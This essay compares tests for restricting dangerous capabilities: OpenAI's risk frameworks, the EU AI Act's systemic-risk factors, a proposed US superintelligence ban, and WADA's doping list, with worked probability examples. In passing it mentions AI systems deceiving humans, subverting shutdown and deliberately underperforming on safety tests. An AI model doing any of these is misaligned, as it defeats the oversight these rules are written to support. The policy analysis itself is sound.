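OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in use alongside it, but the newer document has a different list of risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers much of what one would expect under persuasion, including influence operations and election interference.

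The severity standard is also much lower than in the 2025 framework. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI again says it identifies risks through a holistic assessment, but this time without the five criteria.

Less has changed in practice than the new list suggests. For biological and cyber risks, the upper two tiers reuse the old High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For other risks, a legal duty to list a capability doesn't provide a way to measure it. Manipulation has no worked-out tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is close to what it was already doing in 2025. Nuclear threats are also on the list, but OpenAI repeats that it cannot fully study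 them without classified information.

In the later framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI makes all of these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

### The EU's seven factors

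To put a model below the compute threshold in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, the European Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the text, which has seven factors:

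- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- (c) training compute, which the Commission can count in FLOP or infer from estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- (e) results on benchmarks and other capability tests, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has;
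- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't weight these factors or set a minimum number that a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". The Commission must consider the factors, but it can decide that some matter very little in a particular case.

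Parameter count, training data and compute are so closely related that anyone who knows two can usually estimate the third, so high values on all three amount to perhaps two independent pieces of evidence. Test results and the kinds of input and output are better evidence of what the model can do, while user numbers indicate how many people a failure might affect.

The compute presumption is enough to put a model in the class unless the provider rebuts it, whereas having 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about market impact, which is one of the seven factors. The Commission might still argue that reach is enough by itself, since Recital 111 treats a significant market impact as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but it would have to make that argument as part of an overall assessment.

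Two hypothetical models were each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One is a distilled model that does nearly as well on tests as the world's best models, can use many tools, and has 300 business customers. The other is a mediocre office assistant with 40,000 business customers. The Commission could make a reasonable case for designating the distilled model because of its abilities, or the office assistant because of its reach. It could also designate both or neither. The providers couldn't predict the decision from the annex, whereas they could check their models against a compute threshold.

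Despite this uncertainty, the approach lets the Commission respond to what training compute misses. Test results can reveal the abilities of a distilled model, or of one that improves when it has longer to think. According to Recital 111, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, which is a good reason to allow designation after release. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

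Recital 111 treats systemic risk as a result of "particularly high capabilities", so the seven factors in the annex are meant to identify models that are powerful or widespread. None of the factors is a particular harm. The mention of biological sequences comes closest, but that is a type of data. OpenAI's test begins with a catastrophe and identifies capabilities that could cause it. A model that was unusually good at virology but otherwise ordinary would be an obvious concern under that test. To designate it under the annex, the Commission would have to give a lot of weight to a few specialised test results.

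### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill has the simplest structure of the three and is by far the harshest. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it in early September 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on 23 September. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

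*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, a system qualifies if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

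Cappelletti's description of the bill as unveiled uses "exceeds", while the summary uses "match or exceed". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, the level at which AI could equal human reasoning. A ban on AI that matches humans would therefore begin a stage earlier than a ban on AI that exceeds them.

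The bill goes further than superintelligence itself. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the magazine Reason, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The ban on deployment includes use inside the company that made the system. Reason and Roll Call between them identify five of the traits:

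- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- the capacity to give "uplift", or added help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

A system can fall under the ban in eight ways, by meeting either of two definitions of superintelligence or by having any of six precursor traits. A developer would have to show that its system avoids all eight. Some of the traits also contain alternatives. For example, help with any one of the three kinds of weapon is enough.

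A separate pause would halt development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment. Casar said the pause would not cover every AI system.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

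The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary therefore seems to allow for repairing some systems, but it doesn't explain how a company could lawfully possess one during the repair.

Many of the bill's precursor traits also appear on OpenAI's lists. OpenAI tracks research automation, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons, and studies deception and nuclear weapons as research categories. The two differ mainly in how much ability they require and what happens once a model has it. OpenAI would require tighter security for a model that helped its researchers as much as a good engineering assistant does. Under the bill, prosecutors could argue that the same model "greatly" accelerated AI research and that possessing it was a crime. The bill's list also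 doesn't require, as OpenAI does, that a harm be measurable and net new.

In a press release, the sponsors have described existing models as able to hack into computers and to automate research on smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built. That follows fairly directly if the sponsors' description is right, though a court might read the traits more narrowly. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who agrees may see a ban on today's most capable models as the bill's purpose rather than a drafting mistake.

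That argument is about control. Casar also focused on control when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill, arguing that Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control". But neither definition of superintelligence includes a test of whether people can control the system. Both use high ability as a proxy for being uncontrollable. This is cautious if no one can demonstrate control over a very capable system, but it leaves no exemption for a developer who can.

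Casar has since suggested a narrower alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). In a November podcast interview that Reason quotes, Casar called such a bill a priority for the next Congress. It would replace the list of six traits with a single criterion, so its scope would depend heavily on how Congress defined recursive self-improvement.

### The three tests side by side

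If a model gave novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, OpenAI could release it once the company judged its safeguards good enough. In the EU, the model's provider would face stricter duties if the model exceeded the compute threshold or if the Commission designated it, and the weapons ability would be only part of the evidence for designation. In the United States, even possessing the model would be illegal if the bill became law. These outcomes differ partly because the tests combine their criteria differently, and partly because they use different criteria and attach different consequences.

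| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Annex XIII of the EU AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Plausible; measurable; severe; net new; instantaneous or irremediable | Parameters; data; compute; inputs and outputs; test results; market reach; end-users | Two definitions of superintelligence and six precursor traits |
| Rule of combination | All-of: all five | Overall assessment, with no weights | Any-of: one is enough |
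| Unit listed | Areas of capability | Individual general-purpose models | Traits, with the ban applying to any system that has one |
| Consequence | Testing, then safeguards or a halt in development if a model reaches a threshold | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | A ban on development, possession, funding and deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years |
| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The European Commission | Congress writes the list; a new federal department enforces it |

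## How much does the rule of combination matter?

Two tests with equally good criteria can produce very different lists of restricted capabilities if they combine the criteria differently. An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect can be.

Suppose each criterion is a yes-or-no question that is sometimes answered wrongly. A dangerous capability meets it with probability 0.8, and a harmless one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the criteria are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. A test's *hit rate* is the share of dangerous capabilities it designates, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones it designates. A test with a single criterion has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

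### Hits and false alarms

A capability can satisfy a two-of-three rule by meeting all three criteria or exactly two. A dangerous capability meets all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. It can meet exactly two in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The hit rate is 0.512 + 3 × 0.128 = 0.896. For a harmless capability, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.008 + 3 × 0.032 = 0.104. The two-of-three rule does better than a single criterion on both measures because a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the result when the other two are correct.

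An all-of rule with five criteria, like OpenAI's test, has a hit rate of 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2⁵ = 0.0003. Under an any-of rule with six criteria, like the American bill's list of precursor traits, a capability avoids designation only if it meets none of them. The chance of that is 0.2⁶ = 0.00006 for a dangerous capability and 0.8⁶ = 0.262 for a harmless one, so the hit rate is 0.9999 and the false-alarm rate is 0.738.

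The reliability of the resulting list also depends on how common dangerous capabilities are. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 candidate capabilities are dangerous, so 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous ones designated (of 50) | Harmless ones designated (of 950) | Share of the list that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
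| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.104 | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| All of five | 0.328 | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Any of six | 0.9999 | 0.738 | 50 | 701 | 7% |

The any-of rule restricts all 50 dangerous capabilities, along with 14 harmless ones for each dangerous one. The all-of rule almost never restricts anything harmless, but it misses 34 of the 50 dangerous capabilities. The two-of-three rule restricts 45 of the dangerous capabilities and a tenth of the 950 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its list is harmless.

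These shares depend on the proportion of candidates that are dangerous. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives how to adjust the probability for each case when the proportion of positive cases changes. If half of the candidates were dangerous, 90% of those on the two-of-three list would be too; if only 1% were, the figure would be 8%. A regulator can therefore raise this percentage without changing the criteria by screening candidates first, for instance with a compute threshold, though the screen will exclude some dangerous ones.

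Requiring more than one criterion but not all of them works much better in this example. With six criteria, requiring two instead of one cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.738 to 0.345, while the hit rate stays above 0.998. Requiring three gives a hit rate of 0.983 and a false-alarm rate of 0.099, both better than requiring two of three. With five criteria, requiring four instead of all five raises the hit rate from 0.328 to 0.737, and the false-alarm rate is still only 0.007.

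The analysis so far assumes that the criteria are separate attempts to detect the same thing, but that isn't true of every test. OpenAI's criteria are partly a definition of the risks it wants to track, and a risk that isn't severe doesn't belong on that list, however plausible it is. An all-of rule makes sense when each criterion is a necessary part of the danger, but it requires assessors to be very reliable. If they recognise each of five features with probability 0.8, a capability that has all five has only a one-in-three chance of designation. Raising that chance to 90% would require them to recognise each feature about 98% of the time.

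### When the decider controls one criterion

The spirit of sport, one of the three anti-doping criteria, is vague enough to leave much to the decider's judgment. To see how this can affect a two-of-three rule, suppose that two criteria work as before and the decider has complete discretion over the third.

The same written two-of-three rule can produce different lists, depending on how the decider judges the third criterion. If the decider always finds it met, a capability needs to meet only one of the other two. The hit rate is then 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so 12% of the capabilities on the list are dangerous. If the decider never finds it met, a capability must meet both of the others. The hit rate is then 0.8² = 0.64 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2² = 0.04, so 46% of the capabilities on the list are dangerous.

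The third criterion matters only when the other two disagree. That happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, for dangerous and harmless capabilities alike. If the decider finds the third criterion met in a proportion *d* of those cases, then:

- hit rate = 0.64 + 0.32 × *d* (for dangerous capabilities)
- false-alarm rate = 0.04 + 0.32 × *d* (for harmless ones)

A decider who tossed a coin would have *d* = 0.5 for both kinds, which gives 0.80 and 0.20, the same rates as a single criterion. An uninformative third criterion therefore removes all the benefit of adding two criteria to the first. But a decider who used discretion to resolve 95% of the disagreements correctly would achieve 0.944 and 0.056, which is better than the original two-of-three rule.

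Decision-makers with an agenda could find the third criterion met for capabilities they already wanted to restrict and unmet for the rest, which would give them control of about a third of all decisions. They still couldn't designate a capability that failed both of the other criteria or spare one that met both. The two-of-three rule therefore limits discretion if the other two criteria are reasonably firm, but does so very little if they are flexible as well.

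### When criteria fail together

Real criteria are rarely independent. If a model's parameter count is misleading, its training data and compute often are too. A model that deliberately does badly on safety tests could produce misleading results on several of them at once.

In the extreme case, all the criteria always agree. Rules that require two of three, all of five or any of six criteria then all have rates of 0.80 and 0.20, because the criteria after the first add no information.

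In an intermediate case, the criteria would all give the same answer half the time, with that answer having the usual chance of being right, and would be independent the other half. Each rate is then the average of the rate for independent criteria and the rate for a single criterion. The two-of-three rule's rates change from 0.896 and 0.104 to 0.848 and 0.152, so it loses half of its advantage over a single criterion.

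The other two rules lose more of their main advantages. Under the all-of rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.10, and the share of designated capabilities that are dangerous falls from 98% to 23%. The any-of rule goes from missing about one dangerous capability in 16,000 to missing one in ten. The all-of rule does catch a larger share of dangerous capabilities than before (0.564), and the any-of rule designates a smaller share of harmless ones (0.469). But a regulator who had chosen the any-of rule because it missed almost nothing would be badly mistaken about its safety.

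Elkan describes the same problem in machine learning. Classifiers that assume features are independent within each class tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually still rank the cases correctly. People who count criteria are likely to make a similar mistake. Five criteria that agree may reflect only one or two separate observations, even though they look like overwhelming evidence.

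### The cost of each mistake

Choosing a rule also requires a view of how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a capability is dangerous, given everything the regulator knows. Let C_false be the cost of restricting a harmless capability and C_miss the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Designating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and not designating it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Designation is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

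*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a dangerous capability is as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator should designate whatever is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 1% chance of danger, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.1%. Elkan notes that it can likewise be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

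Doctors know this as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the model's formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. It is the same rule, with *B* as the loss from a miss and *H* as the harm from a false alarm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

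The rule also determines how many criteria a test should require. In the example, meeting a criterion multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and failing one divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 19, since 5% of candidates are dangerous. With three independent criteria, the results are:

| Criteria met | Probability of danger | Designate if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a false alarm |
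|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 1,216 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 76 |
| 2 | 17% | 4.75 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.3 |

A two-of-three rule is the right choice if a miss is between about 5 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 76 times, meeting one criterion should be enough. Above 1,216 times, the regulator should designate every candidate, even those that meet none of the criteria.

With five criteria, a capability that meets four has a 77% chance of being dangerous. An all-of rule would leave it unrestricted, which is sensible only if a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss. With six criteria, a capability that meets just one has about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous, and designating it makes sense only if a miss is nearly 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An epidemic might be that much worse than unnecessary paperwork, but it is much harder to argue that it is that much worse than banning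 a harmless system that millions of people rely on.

Two things limit how far the prospect of catastrophe can lower the threshold. The first is that C_miss should include only the harm the restriction would have prevented. In the medical version, *B* is the benefit of treatment to the patient, which can be small even if the disease is terrible. If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1% when the restriction would prevent all of the harm and about 1% when it would prevent only a tenth.

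The other problem is that nobody knows the numbers very well. Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A regulator who can't tell whether the probability of danger is 0.01% or 1% can't use a threshold of 0.1% to decide. Treating the failure to restrict a dangerous capability as infinitely bad doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and the regulator has to restrict everything with any chance of being dangerous.

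Even in medicine, where the numbers are better, clinicians haven't used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. They suggest this is partly because patients and doctors don't weigh benefits and harms equally, so they add to the formula a multiplier for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment. A legislature could similarly decide that a harm it causes counts for more than one it fails to prevent, and the formula would make that value judgement explicit.

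### Weighted scores and the ranking of drug harms

Counting criteria treats them all as equally informative. Suppose one criterion in the example were right 95% of the time and the other two were still right 80% of the time. If only the better criterion indicated danger, the odds of danger would go up slightly, by a factor of 19/16, but a two-of-three rule would not designate the capability as dangerous.

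A weighted score avoids this. The regulator scores a capability on each criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. It designates any capability whose total reaches a set threshold. The two-of-three rule is a special case in which every weight is 1, every score is 0 or 1, and the threshold is 2. With a wider scale, a capability can partly meet a criterion, and a very high score on one criterion can make up for low scores on others.

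The best-known attempt to rank dangerous things this way is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), which scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. An earlier ranking by Nutt and others averaged nine criteria, and critics objected to both the choice of criteria and the lack of weights.

Nine of the new criteria concerned harm to users: death, physical damage and mental impairment (each split into direct and indirect effects), dependence, loss of things like a job or housing, and loss of relationships. The remaining seven concerned harm to others: injury, crime, environmental damage, family problems, damage abroad, economic cost and the decline of communities.

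At a one-day workshop, a group of drug experts gave 100 points to the most harmful drug on each criterion and scored the others in proportion, so that a drug with 50 points was half as harmful. They then had to make the scales comparable, since the worst drug for the environment may do much less damage than the worst drug for mortality. They used *swing weighting*, which compares the step from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same step on another. The experts judged how big each difference in harm was and how much they cared about it. They gave indirect deaths, such as those from road accidents and lung cancer, a weight of 100 and direct deaths a weight of 80. A computer program rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

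Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Methamphetamine had 33, powder cocaine 27, tobacco 26 and cannabis 20. Magic mushrooms came last. The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classification in Britain.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that the whole exercise was misguided. One of their objections is that weights are value judgements. Counting deaths can't establish that direct deaths matter 80% as much as indirect ones, and scientists have no special authority to decide that on the public's behalf.

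Later studies concede that point but suggest that the weights matter less than one might expect. Broman (2026), who led an American version of the ranking with Phillips as facilitator, states that "data cannot provide weights". The paper proposes a public consultation in which different groups would set their own. But when the team varied the weights, the results hardly changed. Fentanyl ranked first with 90 points, and it stayed first even when direct deaths were given no weight. Experts from across the EU, who set their own weights for *European rating of drug harms*, gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack 50, almost the same as the British panel.

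This is fairly reassuring about the top of the list, because a drug that scores as harmful on most criteria will have a high total under almost any weights. It is less reassuring about a threshold, which decides the cases in the middle. In *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026), cocaine and methamphetamine were a tenth of a point apart, and a higher estimate of how many people used methamphetamine would have reversed their order. Agreement between panels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the panels used nearly the same criteria and method, and Phillips facilitated both the American and the Canadian meetings.

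What the panels counted seems to have made more difference. Caulkins and colleagues pointed out that the British ranking mostly measured harm to users per person but harm to others across society. Tobacco and the sedative GHB each scored 37 for harm to users, so tobacco scored only about a third more than GHB overall (26 against 19), although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. In response, the Canadian study, whose authors include Nutt and Phillips, took the number of users into account on every criterion. Tobacco came second, with 45 points, behind alcohol with 79. In an Australian study, a similar adjustment moved cigarettes from fifth place to second. But the American panel also considered how many people used each drug and put tobacco eighth, so the composition of the panel or the local drug problem must matter too.

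Another objection is that adding scores can give the same total to substances that pose very different problems. Caulkins and colleagues compare a substance that causes dependence but no harm, like water, with one that is deadly but has no appeal, like arsenic. Neither is much of a drug problem. If dependence and harm were weighted equally, water would score 100 and 0, and arsenic 0 and 100. Both would average 50, the same as a dangerous drug that scored 50 on each. Multiplying the scores would distinguish the drug from water and arsenic, and so would an all-of rule that required some of both dependence and harm. Addition suits harms that accumulate separately, such as crime and pollution, but not features that are dangerous only in combination.

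A threshold on the total can also produce odd results. Any threshold between 27 and 54 on the British scale would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack.

Nutt defended the ranking in "Let not the best be the enemy of the good", published in the journal *Addiction*. According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), he accepted that the ranking was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He also argued that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates. Canadian researchers Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall added that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, and that even a flawed scale would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues replied that if the public has trouble with several dimensions, that problem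 should be overcome rather than used as a reason to drop them.

Nutt is right that a legal classification has to end in one answer, but the evidence doesn't have to be reduced to one number. Caulkins and colleagues propose a table with a column for each type of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for its harms under the current law and one for its projected harms if the law changed. The two rows address their deeper complaint, that even a perfect harm score can't justify a ban without an estimate of what the ban would achieve. Prohibiting alcohol can be a bad idea even if alcohol is the most harmful drug in the country. But the table leaves the final weighing to policymakers, so as a legal test it would be an overall assessment, and nobody could predict the decision from the table alone. A published set of weights is easier to attack, but anyone who disagrees with it can change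 the weights and see whether the answer changes.

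## How does sport decide which substances to ban?

WADA can add a substance or method to the Prohibited List if it meets any two of three equally weighted criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger the athlete's health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. For decades before WADA adopted this test, sports authorities considered only whether a substance or method could improve performance.

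### From one criterion to three

The International Olympic Committee kept the list of banned substances until WADA took it over in 2004. CCES (2025), which runs Canada's anti-doping programme, dates the first edition to 1968, while WADA's *Policy into Practice* (2003) gives 1963. According to WADA, for many years a product went on the list if the prevailing scientific opinion was that it artificially improved performance.

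WADA began work at the end of 1999 as a partnership between sports bodies and governments, and set out to write one code for all sports and countries. *Anti-doping agency approves second draft of proposed global anti-doping code* (Couvrette, 2002) reported that the second draft included changes suggested in 122 comments from federations, governments, anti-doping agencies and others.

The drafters also had to define doping. In *Dying to win*, a set of slides on the second draft, Houlihan traces how the definition shifted. It was first based on the athlete's intent, harm and the effect on performance, then on *strict liability*, under which a banned substance in an athlete's body is an offence whatever the athlete intended. It later changed to performance, unnecessary risk of harm and the spirit of sport, and then back to strict liability. The finished Code uses those three criteria to decide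 what goes on the list, and strict liability to decide whether an athlete has broken the rules.

WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2003) explains in an official comment why the test requires two criteria, using examples of what other rules would ban or allow.

| Criteria met | WADA's example | Eligible for the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | Red meat, carbohydrate loading, training at altitude | No |
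| Health risk only | Smoking | No |
| Performance and spirit of sport | Gene transfer that dramatically improves performance without harming the athlete | Yes |
| Health risk and spirit of sport | Unhealthy misuse of a drug that athletes wrongly believe will help them | Yes |

The last row clearly breaks with the old test, because it lets WADA ban something that doesn't improve performance. Both eligible examples also depend on the spirit of sport criterion. If the Code had only the performance and health criteria, requiring both would leave harmless gene transfer legal, and requiring only one of them would make red meat eligible for a ban. WADA needed a third criterion to get the results it wanted, and the one it chose is much vaguer than the other two.

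### The wording of the test

Article 4.3.1 of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, in force until the end of 2026, makes a substance or method eligible if WADA "in its sole discretion" determines that it meets any two of these criteria:

1. There is evidence that it enhances sport performance or has the potential to, either alone or in combination with something else.
2. There is evidence that using it poses an actual or potential health risk to the athlete.
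3. WADA determines that using it violates the spirit of sport, as the Code's introduction describes it.

A substance needs only the potential to enhance performance or harm health to meet those two criteria. The evidence can be medical or scientific research, a known pharmacological effect or simply experience, so WADA doesn't have to run a trial showing that a drug makes sprinters faster. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* keeps the two-of-three rule but removes this list of evidence, and instead has WADA determine whether a substance meets the criteria after consulting its expert group.

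Under the Code, a substance that meets two criteria "shall be considered for inclusion". WADA can still decide to leave it off the list, and the article has no further criteria for that choice. The two-of-three rule therefore mainly limits what WADA can ban. Many summaries miss this point, including one by Sport Integrity Australia, a government agency, which says that any substance that meets two criteria "will be included".

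The 2021 Code describes the spirit of sport as an ethical striving for excellence, in which athletes work hard to perfect their "natural talents". It then names twelve values, some of them in pairs or groups:

- health
- courage
- teamwork
- fun and joy
- excellence in performance
- character and education
- dedication and commitment
- community and solidarity
- ethics, fair play and honesty
- respect for rules and laws
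- respect for oneself and other participants
- athletes' rights under the Code

The Code doesn't rank these values or specify how many of them a substance must violate. Because health is one of them, WADA could argue that a drug violates the spirit of sport simply because it is dangerous, so the danger alone would satisfy two criteria.

The 2027 Code divides twenty values into three groups. Community, equality, fun and joy, respect and solidarity are values that people find in sport. Athletes demonstrate another eight, including courage, discipline, fair play and honesty. The remaining seven, such as health, fairness and respect for human rights, are "embedded in anti-doping programs". Moving health into this last group weakens the argument for counting it twice, although it remains in the Code's description of the spirit of sport.

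### Other routes onto the list

Some drugs help athletes cheat without making them faster or stronger. A diuretic, for example, increases urine production, which can dilute traces of a steroid. Article 4.3.2 covers these *masking agents* separately. If WADA finds evidence that a substance could hide the use of another banned substance, it "shall also be included" on the list, even if it meets none of the three criteria. The complete test is therefore an any-of rule, under which a substance qualifies either by meeting two of the three criteria or by being a potential masking agent.

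WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* also has a catch-all class, S0, which bans at all times any drug that no government health authority currently approves for human treatment and that no other section of the list addresses. The class includes designer drugs, veterinary medicines, drugs still in trials and drugs that companies have abandoned.

The Code allows WADA to list substances by category, so the experts don't need to assess every new compound. That would often be difficult because little may be known about an experimental drug's effects, particularly on athletes. The catch-all class uses the lack of medical approval as a proxy for danger. It must include some drugs that are harmless and useless to athletes, but this does fairly little harm because few athletes have a good reason to take an unapproved drug. Approval in a single country is enough to take a drug out of the class.

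Several other classes have a similarity clause. After naming dozens of anabolic steroids, for instance, the list adds other substances "with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Either similarity is enough, so a slightly altered version of a listed steroid and an unrelated molecule with the same effect are probably both banned.

New names on the list therefore often clarify an existing ban. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* notes that WADA added pegmolesatide in 2026 as an example of a drug that imitates the hormone erythropoietin (EPO). The class already covered such drugs, but now that this one is named, athletes no longer have to work out whether it is similar enough to be covered.

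### The yearly cycle

WADA described the yearly procedure when it took over the list:

1. A group of scientists and doping experts meets several times a year to consider additions and removals.
2. The group sends its recommendations to WADA's health, medical and research committee, which reviews them.
3. The Executive Committee decides on the new list.
4. WADA publishes it by 1 October, and it takes effect on 1 January.

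The Code also requires WADA to send proposed changes for comment to governments and to the sports bodies that have signed the Code. The Executive Committee approved the 2026 list on 11 September 2025, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* (2025). WADA published it on 24 September, just over three months before it took effect. Federations need that time to change their rules. UKAD's *The 2026 Prohibited List* (2025) adds that athletes can use that time to check their medicines and apply for an exemption. WADA's decision about what to list is final, and athletes cannot challenge it.

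WADA publishes a new edition of the list every year even if nothing has changed, "for the sake of predictability", and can revise it faster if needed. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to argue first that a review is due. The EU's debate over its compute threshold had stalled at roughly that point in April 2026.

The criteria change much less often than the list. The Code took effect in 2004, and WADA had amended it five times before the 2027 revision. Changing it is also slower, because governments and sports bodies around the world have to adapt. In an interview in early December 2026, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the new Code, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Euronews, *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026).

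### Degrees of restriction

WADA can limit a ban to competition. Anabolic steroids, peptide hormones and diuretics are banned at all times, because an athlete could take them in training and months later still benefit or hide the evidence. The ban on stimulants, narcotics, cannabinoids and glucocorticoids (a group of anti-inflammatory drugs) normally runs from 11:59 p.m. on the day before a competition until the competition and its sample collection are over. The rules allow an athlete to take one of these drugs earlier in the week, but the athlete commits an offence if it shows up in a sample from the competition.

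Some bans apply only in particular sports. Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, can steady the hands, so WADA bans them in sports such as shooting. But sports cannot opt out of the general list. The comment in the 2003 Code rejects allowing anabolic steroids in "mind sports", on the grounds that nobody who wants to be called an athlete should take certain basic doping agents.

Two further labels affect the penalty but not the ban. *Specified substances*, such as a stimulant in a cold remedy, are those that an athlete is more likely to have taken for a reason other than performance. Under the 2004 list, which introduced the label, an athlete could get a reduced penalty by establishing that the substance was not meant to enhance performance. *Substances of abuse* are drugs that people often abuse outside sport. The 2026 list names four: cocaine, heroin, ecstasy and THC, the main psychoactive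 compound in cannabis.

For most banned substances, any amount in a sample is an offence, but a few have concentration limits. An athlete with asthma may inhale up to 1,600 micrograms of salbutamol over 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any eight hours. A urine concentration above 1,000 nanograms per millilitre counts as a positive test unless the athlete proves, in a controlled study, that a permitted dose caused it. This is a single threshold within a multi-criteria system. WADA has already put salbutamol on the list, and the threshold separates treatment from doping. If the athlete also takes a diuretic, which could distort the reading, any trace of salbutamol counts as a positive test unless the athlete has an exemption for both drugs.

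A *therapeutic use exemption* lets a particular athlete use a banned substance as medicine. When WADA introduced its standard for these exemptions, an athlete had to meet three conditions:

- going without the drug would cause significant health problems;
- the treatment would not significantly enhance performance;
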